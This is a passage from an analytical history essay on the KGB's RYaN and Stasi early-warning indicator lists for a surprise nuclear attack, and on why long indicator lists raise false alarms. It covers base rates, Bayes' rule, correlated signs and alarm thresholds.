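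The economic signs are the fewest and the least directly connected to a missile launch. They include large banks moving assets abroad, especially to Switzerland, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers, with the meat put into long-term storage. The list also includes civilian airlines handing over aircraft to allied air forces and the telephone company AT&T moving a headquarters from one New Jersey town to an underground shelter in another.

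### What else could produce the signs

Nearly all these signs have other possible causes. The table sorts twelve of them by one likely alternative.

| Other cause | Signs in the catalogue that it could produce |
|---|---|
| A military exercise | Soldiers lose their leave; units hand out protective gear; transport aircraft fly troops from the United States to Europe |
| A distant crisis | The National Security Council holds extraordinary meetings; officials come back early from holiday; police patrol more often around the White House |
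| A hastily arranged summit | Allied leaders arrive in Washington unexpectedly; American ambassadors in NATO capitals all return for consultations; officials keep the president's route secret |
| Routine business | A large museum closes; banks transfer money to Switzerland; farmers slaughter many cattle |

Some signs would fit in several rows. The White House car park could fill up for any of the four reasons. A single event could also produce several signs. If American diplomats were taken hostage, officials would cancel trips, leave dinners early, work on Sunday and post more guards, and the catalogue lists each of these separately. Some entries, including leave bans and protective gear, appear twice, once for the United States and once for the other NATO countries, so an ordinary allied exercise could match both sets.

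The KGB knew that exercises would cause trouble, but its catalogue treats them inconsistently. Unusual activity at NATO headquarters counts as a sign only if it is unrelated to a large command-post exercise. Elsewhere, the catalogue lists large exercises as a sign of attack, and one entry describes troops staying in their garrisons or training areas at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". The entry on museum closures gives repairs as a possible pretext.

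There were grounds for this suspicion, since the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968, as Miles notes. But the catalogue contains no test for telling a pretext from a genuine reason. By the entry's logic, an officer who found builders at work in a closed museum would have been no closer to ruling out an attack, because the work could itself be a pretext.

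### The attack that the compilers imagined

Fischer, Schaefer and colleagues think the whole approach belonged to the age before nuclear weapons. They suggest that the institute had little experience of warning to draw on and relied on the example of the German invasion of 1941. Colom Piella agrees. Launching a missile that is already on standby does not require stored meat or extra factory workers.

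The civil defence entries make some sense if even a government that struck first would expect retaliation and want to protect its people, food and art beforehand. The KGB evidently reasoned this way, because one of the catalogue's tasks concerns medical care after a nuclear counterattack. But evacuating cities and collecting blood on a huge scale would warn the Soviet Union and might lose the attacker the advantage of surprise. American leaders would have had to choose between protecting the population and keeping the secret. Most of the civil defence and economic entries would appear only if they chose protection, whereas the catalogue was meant to detect a surprise attack.

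Fischer also thinks that some entries show how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war. He cites the slaughter of cattle and the stockpiling of oil. East German officers watched for prominent Westerners moving into special shelters while their own government was building bunkers for its political and military elite. In other entries, the compilers seem to assume that Western governments had as much control over society as the Soviet government did. They expected job placement centres to select workers for arms factories, and treated hostile press reports about the Soviet Union as part of a government's preparations. But Western newspapers could become more hostile without government instructions, as they did after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner.

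The entries on NATO's nuclear consultations draw on better information, since NATO headquarters was one place where both the KGB and the Stasi had good agents. The compilers knew the names of alert states and the type of message in which commanders would ask to use nuclear weapons. They also assumed that Washington would consult its allies before a surprise attack, which would mean sharing the secret with more than a dozen governments. NATO had designed these procedures to respond to a Warsaw Pact attack. According to Fischer, the KGB and the Stasi knew this but thought an attacker could use the same procedures.

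Several entries, such as the mass delivery of conventional bombs to airbases, would not help distinguish a nuclear attack from any other kind of war. Shapkin, the KGB's deputy head of foreign intelligence, accepted that many Western measures would not reveal how the enemy had chosen to start a war.

The catalogue also gives very few baselines. Its special indicators often use words such as "unusual", "frequent" and "increased", usually without a normal figure for comparison. One exception is the entry on intelligence summaries from NATO's situation room, which gives the usual rate as one every 24 hours.

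Jones, another contributor to Schaefer and colleagues, judges the catalogue more favourably, as he thinks the full text makes RYaN look more rational and effective than the shorter list that Oleg Gordievsky brought to the West did. For instance, the programme's observers had learned about two presidential aircraft designed to operate during a nuclear war. Jones also mentions American army training material according to which a rush of pizza deliveries to the Pentagon might have revealed the start of the air war against Iraq in January 1991. That example supports watching for officials who work late, but a United Nations deadline for Iraq had just expired and most people already expected a war. The deliveries could have helped someone guess which night it would start, which is much easier than discovering from late working hours that a war is coming at all.

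### Shapkin's objection

When Shapkin met the East Germans in Berlin from 14 to 18 August 1984, he said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off every measure on the list. Wolf recorded Shapkin's conclusion that the services should try to include only indicators that were indispensable to a surprise nuclear attack. Shapkin also warned them not to be misled by the large number of Western measures. They should first try to learn of the political decision itself and obtain the documents behind it, and use the indicators where they could not get that information.

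His argument implies that relying on the list could lead to both missed attacks and false alarms. If the United States attacked only with the forces already on alert, it would not need to fly troops to Europe, requisition ships or fill blood banks. Observers who checked for those signs would accurately report that all was normal, which would be falsely reassuring. An exercise or a crisis, meanwhile, could produce dozens of the listed signs without an attack following.

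At least some of the military signs were worth watching for, even though an attack could happen without them. An attacker hoping to destroy the Soviet arsenal in one blow might want to use more than a third of its own. Getting the remaining bombers and submarines ready would leave traces, even if it took little time. There was little reason to watch for the signs involving cattle.

Applied strictly, Shapkin's rule would have left a very short list. An attack by forces on alert requires a decision and an order to launch, and perhaps some arrangement for the leaders to survive. The KGB lacked the kind of source in Washington it needed to detect the decision or the order. The rule would also have removed most of the entries that ordinary observers could check.

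The KGB did not apply it strictly. On 27 August, nine days after the talks ended, Wolf's deputy sent the catalogue, which still included the museums and the cattle, to the Stasi's head of signals intelligence. The deputy asked him to use it in preparing contributions to the East Germans' own catalogue, which was due for review in October. According to Wolf, the East Germans had agreed to bring their catalogue strictly into line with the KGB's and to pay attention to limiting its length, although it would have been hard to do both.

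### The Stasi's 292 indicators

According to the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), the catalogue had 292 indicators by the spring of 1986, of which 226, or 77 per cent, were "covered, though to varying degree". Fischer found the meaning of "covered" unclear. It probably meant that some agent, office or listening post could watch for the sign, because the same passage calls for better monitoring of the remaining indicators.

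The percentage makes the coverage look better than it was. A service could reach a high percentage by covering every blood bank and customs post in West Germany and still have nobody in a position to see an attack coming. The report called for further efforts on the political and military leadership in particular, who would order a nuclear attack, and admitted that there was no reliable means of monitoring the enemy's strategic nuclear forces, which would carry it out.

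Historians disagree about whose catalogue had 292 entries. In the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Schaefer attributes them to the KGB's catalogue of 1984, while Fischer attributes them to the Stasi's. Jones writes that the KGB's seven binders had evolved into a list of 292 by May 1986, and Miles likewise says that the list was not final until that year. The surviving KGB catalogue has only 197 special indicators, or 272 entries if every task and main measure is counted. Fischer's reading seems the most likely, because neither total matches and the East Germans were compiling their own version on the Soviet model, to which they added targets in West Germany. The list also seems not to have been finished in 1986, because the report that gives the figure of 292 also proposes additions.

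The East Germans saw that a long list was a problem. One of their projects for 1986, two years after Shapkin's visit, was to identify key indicators, the ones that rarely appear unless an attack is being prepared. According to the Stasi report, they had until then collected as many indicators as possible and marked those that seemed least ambiguous. Fischer found no evidence that either service ever ranked its indicators or gave them numerical weights.

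In the same report, the Stasi proposed an annual supplement to the catalogue and attached more than forty new signs. Many came from the border and customs services, which could observe things that spies abroad could not. The signs included West Berlin's leading figures moving their belongings out of the city, Western tourists leaving early or not turning up for holidays they had booked, and drug companies making more vaccine than current outbreaks required. Observing these signs took little extra effort, because the travellers and goods had to pass East German officials anyway. But the signs could also easily appear when no attack was planned. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the month in which the Stasi drew up the additions, and a nuclear accident could make tourists cancel their trips and border guards step up their checks.

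Under some of the additions, opposite changes could both be signs of war. These included a fall or a rise in traffic between West Germany and West Berlin, and the reinforcement of Western spies working under official cover or a reduction in their activity. Watching for changes in both directions is reasonable up to a point, since any sharp departure from normal may mean something, and according to the Stasi report, analysts can judge unusual events only against a continuously observed normal situation. But another proposed sign was that Western intelligence services were keeping to their usual routine when other changes would suggest more activity. A rise, a fall or no change in their activity could therefore each count as evidence of an attack.

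Shapkin was due back in Berlin in February 1987. The Stasi's *Plan for Consultations with the Delegation of the KGB* (1987) lists the development of new indicators among the subjects for discussion, but not the removal of old ones.

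## How observers were told to report, and what they sent back

KGB officers abroad worked from shorter instructions than the 1984 catalogue, which was for headquarters. According to Fischer, stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some developing countries received their first RYaN requirements in November 1981. In January 1982 Moscow told them to give the subject high priority in their annual plans. In March it posted the senior officer who coordinated these requirements to Washington to oversee collection there.

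### The telegram of February 1983

The best-known instruction is a telegram that Moscow sent on 17 February 1983 to Arkadi Guk, the head of the KGB's London station. Jones (2013) explains in *The 1983 War Scare*, a collection of declassified documents, that each station chief received a version addressed to him by name and marked "strictly personal". Gordievsky carried Guk's copy out of the embassy in his pocket and gave it to his British handler, according to an extract on CrimeReads from Ben Macintyre's biography of Gordievsky.

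Moscow called the work a permanent assignment. Officers were to look systematically for any American plan for a nuclear missile attack and watch continually for signs that the West had decided to use nuclear weapons or was making immediate preparations to do so. An officer who found nothing would therefore have to keep looking.

The telegram's attachment listed seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. The tasks covered the leaders who would decide on nuclear war, the places where they would do so, their lines of communication, and the shelters they might use. Officers also had to observe nuclear weapons stores, military installations and the security services, and to find out about the heads of churches and banks. They were to count the windows lit at night in important government buildings and the cars outside, and to watch for a sharp rise in the number of cattle killed at slaughterhouses.

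Moscow told officers to locate several thousand blood donor centres, record the price of blood, and report at once if the number of centres or the price rose sharply. In effect it was asking for a baseline, which it seldom did for other signs. But blood donors in Britain were not paid, so there was no price to record.

Jones thinks that many of these observations would have been very poor indicators of a nuclear attack, but that watching missile depots, communications and the main decision-makers might have revealed a real one. Those targets were also the hardest for an embassy officer to get near. Anyone could count cars, so a station with few good agents would probably have had the most to report on the weakest indicators.

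A second attachment described how the United States or NATO would probably start a nuclear war. It accurately summarized the five American levels of military readiness and assumed that a long period of preparation would follow the decision to attack. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the KGB expected this period to last seven to ten days. With that much time, an officer who drove past a ministry every evening might notice a change and report it before the attack. Shapkin later pointed out that an attacker could use only forces already on alert, in which case there might be no such period of preparation.

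Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew published the telegram in 1991, but they reproduced only the first page in facsimile and printed the rest in English translation, so most of it cannot be checked against the Russian text. The KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982 mention stronger efforts to detect a sudden attack, and in 1984 Bulgarian intelligence told its agents to monitor NATO diplomats and the combat readiness of neighbouring countries. These documents confirm that the programme existed, but not the wording of each task sent to London. The KGB's later catalogue also lists blood collection and the slaughter of cattle, which makes it more likely that the translation is faithful on those points.

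### Gordievsky's vicious circle

Gordievsky described RYaN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". As Jones summarizes it in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more.

The circle began with officers who did not believe in the threat. The more experienced ones in London saw no appetite in the West for a nuclear war, and Guk thought Moscow's demands ridiculous. Yet nobody told headquarters about its mistake over the price of blood. According to Gordievsky's memoirs, cited by the Nuclear Museum, his colleagues kept quiet because they did not want to lose face by contradicting headquarters. An officer who corrected the error would have implied that his superiors did not understand the country they were watching, and he would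 have gained little by it.

Moscow also made failing to report a sign seem more dangerous than reporting a harmless one, which only meant sending another cable. RYaN's slogan was "Don't miss it!", and the order behind it outlasted Andropov, who died in February 1984. That September, KGB chairman Chebrikov wrote in a letter published by the National Security Archive (2018) that the "most important" task was still not to miss a real threat of nuclear attack.

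If an officer thought that missing a real sign would be a thousand times worse for him than reporting a false one, he would be better off reporting any sign that he thought had more than about a one in a thousand chance of being real. He could be almost certain that the lights in the ministry meant nothing and still have an incentive to send the cable. The figure of a thousand is invented, and the assumption that a missed sign was worse for an officer than a false report is inferred from the wording of the orders, not from records of how Moscow treated officers who got it wrong.

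An observer could, without lying, report an accurate count and leave out his doubts, because expressing them might get him into trouble. The station chief had a similar reason to pass the cable on, since RYaN was a priority in his annual plan and he needed something to report on it.

Moscow had sent similar questions to London and other stations, so any agreement among their cables partly reflected its own instructions. If officers in five capitals all reported activity at night in government buildings, an analyst might see a pattern across NATO, even though Moscow had asked all five to look at the windows. According to Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington whom Fischer cites, material from RYaN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. From November 1982 the leader reading them was Andropov, who had launched the programme, so an analyst who dismissed the signs would have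 been contradicting him.

Headquarters then told the stations that RYaN had become more urgent. Officers who spent more time looking found more to report, as they would have even in a peaceful month. Someone in Moscow would have had to ask how much of the increase in reports came from Western activity and how much from the KGB's own demand for them to break the cycle.

Gordievsky is a strong witness for the first half of this account, since he worked in the London station and copied its instructions. He was less well placed to know how Moscow read the replies. Guk, the station chief, merely "paid lip service" to the demands, according to Macintyre's extract, so he might have sent dull reports that satisfied the requirement without alarming anyone. In the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Fischer admits that the stark tone of Gordievsky's cables and accounts had mesmerised him and other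 commentators. He also corrects Gordievsky's claim that RYaN began to wind down in mid-1984, saying that the KGB was expanding it at the time.

### Changes to the reporting system

The expansion changed the instructions observers received. Wolf recorded in August 1984 that the KGB's new RYaN division was writing instructions for selected officers stationed abroad under official cover. Each officer would get about five pages of explanation, then one or two tasks in each of the catalogue's five areas. The instructions would also list what he had to report immediately and what could go into a monthly report.

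The officers would not see the list of indicators. Wolf gives two reasons, secrecy and the wish to avoid boilerplate language. An officer who knows that headquarters is looking for "extraordinary meetings" may use that phrase for any meeting that runs late. If he has only a general task, he has to describe what he saw, and someone else decides whether it matches an indicator. But an officer who never sees an entry can't point out that it is wrong. The London officers saw the entry on blood prices and failed to correct it, but under the new system a braver colleague might not have had the chance to.

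Officers were to send their reports directly to the head of KGB foreign intelligence and, at the same time, to the unit that supervised them. This saved time, but a report could reach the top before anyone who knew the officer had commented on it. The KGB also planned to remove anything that could identify a source before passing raw intelligence to the section that monitored the indicators. Removing these details protected agents but made false confirmation harder to detect, because analysts might not be able to tell that two reports came from the same official.

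Jones suggests on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, that the KGB may have created the new division in response to false alerts in November 1983, but Wolf's note does not mention any. The note describes a need to assess constantly whether events really amounted to a crisis, which Jones reads as Wolf's own concern. But the passage is about the duties of one of the Soviet division's sections, so it is better evidence that the KGB had recognised the problem than that Wolf had doubts.

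East Germany set up its own channels under Order 1/85, which Mielke signed on 15 February 1985. It required every Stasi unit to immediately forward information about a possible nuclear attack to one department of Wolf's foreign intelligence branch. The department analysed this information and shared it with Mielke, his deputies, military intelligence and the KGB. Heads of units had to take personal charge of the agents who could supply it and make sure they could be reached instantly in any situation.

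Until then, according to Fischer, the KGB and the Stasi had mostly communicated with agents at secret meetings or through hidden packages, which was safe but slow. They now began giving selected agents equipment for sending urgent messages. In his speech *At the Enlarged Collegium Meeting on 7 June 1985*, Mielke (1985) told his senior officers that each minute gained could be of the utmost importance. He also warned that the enemy might use deception to cause wrong assessments, with dangerous results. Speed and caution were hard to reconcile, because checking for deception takes time.

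The East Germans separated urgent reports from the rest. Under rules the Stasi described in 1986, an observer with urgent news sent an "instant message" to the situation room, preferably after telephoning ahead. Only these messages carried the reference "Message on 1/85". Less urgent facts went through the usual channels. The label would stay useful only while it was rare, but the people deciding whether to use it still had more to fear from holding back a real sign than from sending a harmless one.

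The situation room, which Mielke wanted running around the clock from early November 1985, was the more important safeguard. Its staff followed events continuously so they could compare an unusual report with the normal picture. A duty officer who had followed the manoeuvres every autumn would be less likely to mistake the latest ones for mobilisation. The Stasi also hid the purpose of the work from most agents. This made it harder for agents to supply what they thought their superiors wanted, but it also meant they might not report something important they had seen.

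These measures improved how reports were handled once someone had decided to send them, but did less to improve that decision. Neither Wolf's note nor Order 1/85 gives observers credit for establishing that a suspicious sign was harmless.

### Monthly reports, 1986 to 1989

Twenty of the KGB's monthly RYaN reports survive in German translation in the Stasi's files. The earliest covers August 1986 and the last covers April 1989. Headquarters in Moscow compiled them as digests, so they show how it interpreted the material and what it told its ally, not what an officer in London or Bonn had written.

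The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986) belongs to a series of reports. The one for September 1986 covers the start of NATO's autumn manoeuvres. At times up to 270,000 troops, more than 2,000 aircraft and 250 ships were fully ready for combat. The KGB described the presence of three American aircraft carrier groups and a battleship armed with cruise missiles as worrisome, but it attributed the activity to the annual exercises and did not suggest that they were cover for an attack.

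The same report mentions that the United States had bought large amounts of blood in the Netherlands. Three years earlier, Moscow had told its officers in London to immediately report any sharp rise in blood buying. This time the KGB said the reason was that about five per cent of American reserves were infected with hepatitis viruses and had to be destroyed. Without that explanation, the purchase would have looked like one of the catalogue's signs of war.

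In October 1987 many Western activities matched indicators in the KGB's catalogue. President Reagan had held several consultations with his closest advisers, members of the National Security Council and leaders of Congress. NATO had used its procedure for urgent consultations, Western embassies had heightened security, and the Americans were moving large quantities of equipment to an airbase in Turkey. Pershing II units had practised reaching high readiness quickly. The KGB attributed most of the activity to tension in the Persian Gulf and most of the rest to NATO's autumn manoeuvres. It concluded that the military activity was comparable to preparations for a major attack on Iran. American warships did destroy Iranian oil platforms on 19 October, so the concern had some basis, but no major attack followed.

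The report for December 1987 is closer in tone to the one Gordievsky might have expected. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that month to eliminate their countries' medium-range missiles, including the Pershing II. The KGB nevertheless noted that American forces were more active than in the same period of the previous year, a comparison that gave it a crude baseline. It also noted that Pershing II units on alert duty had undergone six readiness checks, and called the alerts "cause for heightened attention". It recorded large blood donations in West Germany, Turkey and Belgium, explaining only that they were to replenish reserves. The KGB also reported that activity fell in the second half of the month, which it attributed mainly to the end of the annual training cycle.

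In July 1988, after an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, the KGB also recorded signs that had not appeared. The State Department had not set up a crisis group, though it had on similar occasions. Oil and gold prices had not jumped, and stock markets were calm. A count of only the signs that appeared would have left out this evidence. The KGB concluded that the situation in the region had not worsened in a way that threatened the socialist countries, though it thought the American naval build-up could still lead to a clash.

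Some of the reporting shows signs of exaggeration. In October 1986 the KGB reported that new NATO guidelines provided for using nuclear weapons "preventively" against Warsaw Pact territory in a military conflict. NATO had long reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war, but "preventively" suggests a more aggressive plan. Translation may partly explain the word, since the text went from Russian into German and then English.

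The KGB's choice of what to include exaggerated more subtly, because pages of routine preparations can make the other side look busy getting ready for war even when each item has an innocent explanation. Under a title about a sudden nuclear missile attack, the KGB listed Swiss shelter plans, Norwegian oil-rig drills and, in April 1989, emergency instructions for American tax officials. In the April 1989 report, the last that survives, it saw no change in the training of NATO's allied forces and said that exercises had gone as planned. It called one thing unusual, the flights of seven B-52 bombers while smaller aircraft were exercising over Europe. On the whole, though, the KGB did not present these signs as evidence of an approaching attack on the Soviet Union. In February 1987 it put the greatest danger of armed conflict in the eastern Mediterranean and Central America.

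### What insiders made of it

Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, called RYaN "window dressing" and described it as regular reports that no country intended to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days. His description fits the reports of the late 1980s fairly well, although the compilers were more watchful than he allowed. Bakatin took over in August 1991 with orders to reform the KGB after its leaders joined a failed coup, and he had little reason to defend its old programmes.

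Wolf was also dismissive in his 1997 memoirs, where he called the war games "a burdensome waste of time" and wrote that orders about them were no more open to discussion than any others. He had carried out those orders in the 1980s, and his service had built a warning system that in some respects went beyond the Soviet one. If he was privately sceptical at the time, his scepticism did not reduce the number of reports. Guk had behaved in much the same way in London.

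Bakatin's account of bored compilers and Gordievsky's account of a frightened headquarters could both be accurate. Gordievsky was describing the early 1980s, when Andropov was in power and the Pershing deployment was approaching. The surviving monthly reports date from after Gorbachev had begun to improve relations with Washington and the KGB had set up a permanent staff to compare the signs. They show that the KGB could explain suspicious signs sensibly in calmer years, but not whether it did so in 1983, or whether the sensible explanations were due to the new staff or just the change of leader.

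A monthly report from November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, would help to settle the question, but none has been found. Jones noted its absence in 2014 and hoped that archives in other former Soviet states would have a copy. The National Security Archive's 2018 release included papers from KGB files in Ukraine, but it does not list such a report. There may never have been one, since the division that later watched the indicators did not exist until July 1984. The nearest surviving document, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, is an East German note dated 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began. In it Kryuchkov says that the KGB is working continuously on RYaN, but the note concerns earlier talks and does not describe what observers were reporting that week.

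## Why a list raises false alarms when attacks are rare

Even if every KGB officer had reported candidly and every analyst in Moscow had read the reports with an open mind, RYaN would still have produced false alarms. Preparations for a nuclear attack are extremely rare, while most of the signs on the lists appear fairly often for other reasons. Even a good indicator is therefore much more likely to have an ordinary cause than to result from preparations for an attack.

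### What one sign is worth

The base rate is how often the feared event happens, before anyone considers new evidence. People often ignore it. Heuer (1999), in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of a CIA book on the psychology of analysis, gives the example of an American pilot who comes under fire from a jet at twilight during the Vietnam War. The pilot identifies the jet as Cambodian, and tests show that he identifies jets correctly 80 per cent of the time. The jet is still more likely to be Vietnamese, because 85 of every 100 fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 "Cambodian" sightings, or 41 per cent, would be correct.

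Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century clergyman, is the general method for such problems. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, a CIA article about trials of the method in 1967, states it in terms of odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. Zlotnick illustrates this with two boxes of poker chips, one 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue, the other the reverse. A gambler draws chips from one box without knowing which it is, replacing each chip before the next draw. The prior odds are even. A red chip is 1.5 times as probable from the mostly red box, so one red chip makes the odds 3 to 2 in favour of that box. Each blue chip cancels a red one. After 12 red and 8 blue draws, four reds are left uncancelled,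 and the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the mostly red box.

The same calculation works for a sign of attack. The rates here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a government prepares a nuclear attack in one month in 10,000, or about once in 830 years, and a certain sign appears in 90 per cent of those months and in 5 per cent of all others. The sign's likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. When it appears, the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 become 18 to 9,999, and the probability of an attack rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.18 per cent.

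Out of 100,000 months, ten would include attack preparations, and the sign would appear in nine of them. It would also appear in about 5,000 of the ordinary months. A service that raised the alarm every time the sign appeared would be wrong about 555 times for each time it was right.

The sign is still worth having, since seeing it raises the probability of an attack 18-fold. A second sign of the same quality, if it were independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 3 per cent, a third to 37 per cent and a fourth to 91 per cent. This is the best argument for watching several signs, but it holds only if the signs are both good and independent.

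### A longer list

Each indicator added to a list makes observers more likely to notice a real attack, but also more likely to see something harmless that matches the list. According to the Stasi report of 1986, East German observers could watch for 226 indicators. Suppose that each had a 1 per cent chance per month of appearing for an innocent reason, independently of the rest. The chance that none appeared in a given month would be 0.99^226, or about 10 per cent, so at least one would appear in about 90 per cent of months in which nobody was planning an attack. With a list of 20 indicators, the figure would be 18 per cent.

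A rate of 1 per cent is low for many of the entries. For example, it would mean that officials unexpectedly left a dinner early only about once in eight years.

Analysts could ignore single signs and wait for several. On the same assumptions, five or more would appear together in about 8 per cent of months, so requiring five would still cause roughly one false alarm a year. It would also miss an attack if observers saw only four of the preparations. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because innocent signs tend to occur together.

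### Ten signs from one exercise

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs together only if the signs are independent, which means that, in a month without an attack, seeing one of them makes the others no more likely. If an analyst saw ten signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, and multiplied by 18 ten times without considering independence, the calculated odds of an attack would be more than 300 million to one in favour, despite the very low base rate.

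Military exercises break this condition. Suppose the other side holds an exercise one month in twelve, and half of its exercises set off all ten signs. All ten will then appear together in one ordinary month in 24, or about 4.2 per cent of ordinary months. Suppose also that preparations for a real attack would set off all ten half the time. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is then 50 divided by 4.2, or about 12, and the probability of an attack when all ten appear is about 0.12 per cent.

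This is lower than the 0.18 per cent for one sign alone, for two reasons. The first sign appears in 5 per cent of ordinary months, and in most of those months an exercise produces the other nine as well, so seeing them rules out few of the innocent explanations. A real attack is also less likely to produce all ten signs than to produce the first one.

Knowing whether an exercise is under way would help the analyst most. Without an exercise, ten signs at once would be very alarming because they would be unlikely to occur together by chance, but during one they are almost no evidence of an attack. An attacker could still use an exercise as cover, as the KGB suspected, but to detect such an attack analysts would need a sign that exercises rarely produce, rather than more of the usual signs.

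Zlotnick's remedy was to combine items so closely connected that appraising them separately would count the same evidence twice. He treated successive photographs of one missile site as a single piece of evidence, and did the same with broadcasts on one propaganda theme. The KGB catalogue breaks this rule several times. It has six entries on blood donation, including a mass campaign, publicity on television, more mobile stations and extra staff. One national appeal for blood after an earthquake could set off most of them.

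The rule is harder to apply when the signs look unrelated. For example, a single exercise can cause both a ban on leave and a flight of transport aircraft. Reports can also share a source. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a mathematical model of when to warn that treats connected sources as one. Blum and Paté-Cornell admit that this may be impossible if the analyst does not know where a report came from. The KGB's plan to strip identifying details from its reports would have created this difficulty.

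### How much evidence should be enough

Someone must set a threshold for how strong the evidence has to be before raising an alarm. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) explains this choice with a theory that engineers developed for radar operators. An operator who lowers the threshold misses fewer aircraft but mistakes more flocks of birds for aircraft. Raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold therefore cannot reduce both errors, which requires better evidence or better use of it.

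The threshold for an alarm should depend on the harm each kind of error does, not on the proportion of correct judgements. In the example above, a service that never warned of anything would be right in 9,999 months out of 10,000. Suppose a missed attack is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the ratio imagined earlier for the London officer's cables. Then the single sign that raised the probability of attack to 0.18 per cent would justify an alarm, even though nearly all such alarms would be false.

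The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Sending a cable or asking another observer to look may be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack is one in a thousand. If the response is a pre-emptive nuclear strike, a false alarm starts the war that the warning was supposed to prevent. The false alarm is then about as harmful as a missed attack, or worse, since even a well-founded strike would probably not prevent all retaliation. The probability of an attack would have to be well above one half before a strike could make sense even on these narrow terms. A government therefore needs several thresholds, with the most dangerous responses reserved for the strongest evidence.

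American missile warning worked in stages like these. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) study of accidental nuclear war reports that from 1977 to 1983, ambiguous sensor readings led to between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year. No more than two a year reached the second stage, where officers assessed the threat. The third stage, at which the president would have decided whether to launch, is not known to have occurred. Hundreds of false alarms were tolerable because almost all ended with a brief check.

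Warning also has a deadline. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst can warn now or wait for another signal, and should wait only while that signal is likely to be worth the delay. Every alert must have some downside, or the analyst would warn immediately. The KGB officers in London had little reason to wait, since sending an extra cable had little downside for them.

In the model, the attack is also certain to happen sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption is reasonable for the model's main example, the Pacific in late 1941, but it would have been dangerous in the Cold War, because the nuclear attack that both sides feared never came.

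A recent disaster can also move the threshold too far. In May 1987 the crew of the American warship *Stark* did not treat an approaching Iraqi aircraft as hostile, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, another American warship in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. McClelland thinks the first error probably made commanders more likely to make the second. Experiments show that people change their thresholds when the consequences of errors change, so his inference about the *Vincennes* is plausible, but he does not test it. In Fischer's view, the German invasion of 1941 taught Soviet leaders to assume the worst, a similar shift that lasted for decades.

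### Repeated alarms, deception and missing signs

A long run of false alarms can cause a missed warning, because people stop responding. Grabo listed this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of warning analysis, and the warnings about North Korea before June 1950 are an example. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing on public warnings of hazards, reports that repeated false alarms make people less likely to act, but that a single one usually doesn't if the public understands why it happened. Ministers reading secret reports may behave differently from the public, but the finding suggests that a warning service should find out what caused its false alarms and explain this to its readers.

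The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed nearly 1,200 people, shows how past false alarms can mislead careful analysts. In the two days before it, dozens of mobile phone SIM cards became active in Gaza. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), a report on an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, puts the number at 45. Shin Bet told other security bodies at about three in the morning that the cards might point to an attack, but its officers discounted them because a similar number had become active at the same time a year earlier. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) agrees that earlier activations had turned out to be training exercises, but reports that this time there were far more cards, across a wider area. If so, the officers were right to look for a baseline but misjudged how far the new figure departed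 from it.

The SIM cards were one of at least five warning signs that night. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes an army inquiry which found that intelligence officials had a plausible innocent explanation for each. Explaining signs away one at a time can be as misleading as counting them one at a time. Suppose each explanation had an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the explanations were independent, the chance that all five were right would be only 33 per cent, but if a single exercise explained all five signs, the chance would be 80 per cent. Analysts therefore need to ask whether signs have a common cause before they dismiss them or add them up.

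An enemy who knows or guesses what is on a list can hold so many exercises that the signs become routine, which lowers their likelihood ratio. He can also hide a preparation or do without it, which makes the absence of a sign weaker evidence against an attack. If a sign appears in 90 per cent of attack months and 5 per cent of others, failing to see it cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were. But if the attacker can skip that step half the time, its absence only cuts the odds roughly in half.

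The Soviet survey of mutton prices, if the story is true, relied on the German army preparing for winter, a step it could skip. Defense Media Network describes German crews lighting fires under their vehicles in the winter of 1941 because the lubricants had frozen.

In other cases, silence is a warning. After 26 November 1941, American listeners picked up no radio signals that they could attribute to Japan's aircraft carriers. Some intelligence reports recorded no sign that the fleet was moving, which readers could easily take to mean that it was still in port. Yet American commanders in Hawaii had recognised months earlier that a raiding force might arrive without warning from intelligence. Blum and Paté-Cornell calculate that the silence carried considerable information, because it was more likely if the carriers were taking some routes than others. They knew in hindsight where the carriers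 had gone, although they based their estimates on documents of the time.

Bayes' rule also shows what was wrong with the Stasi's readiness to count a rise, a fall or no change in Western intelligence activity as a sign of war. If seeing a change raises the estimated probability of an attack, seeing none must lower it.

### Nobody knows the base rate

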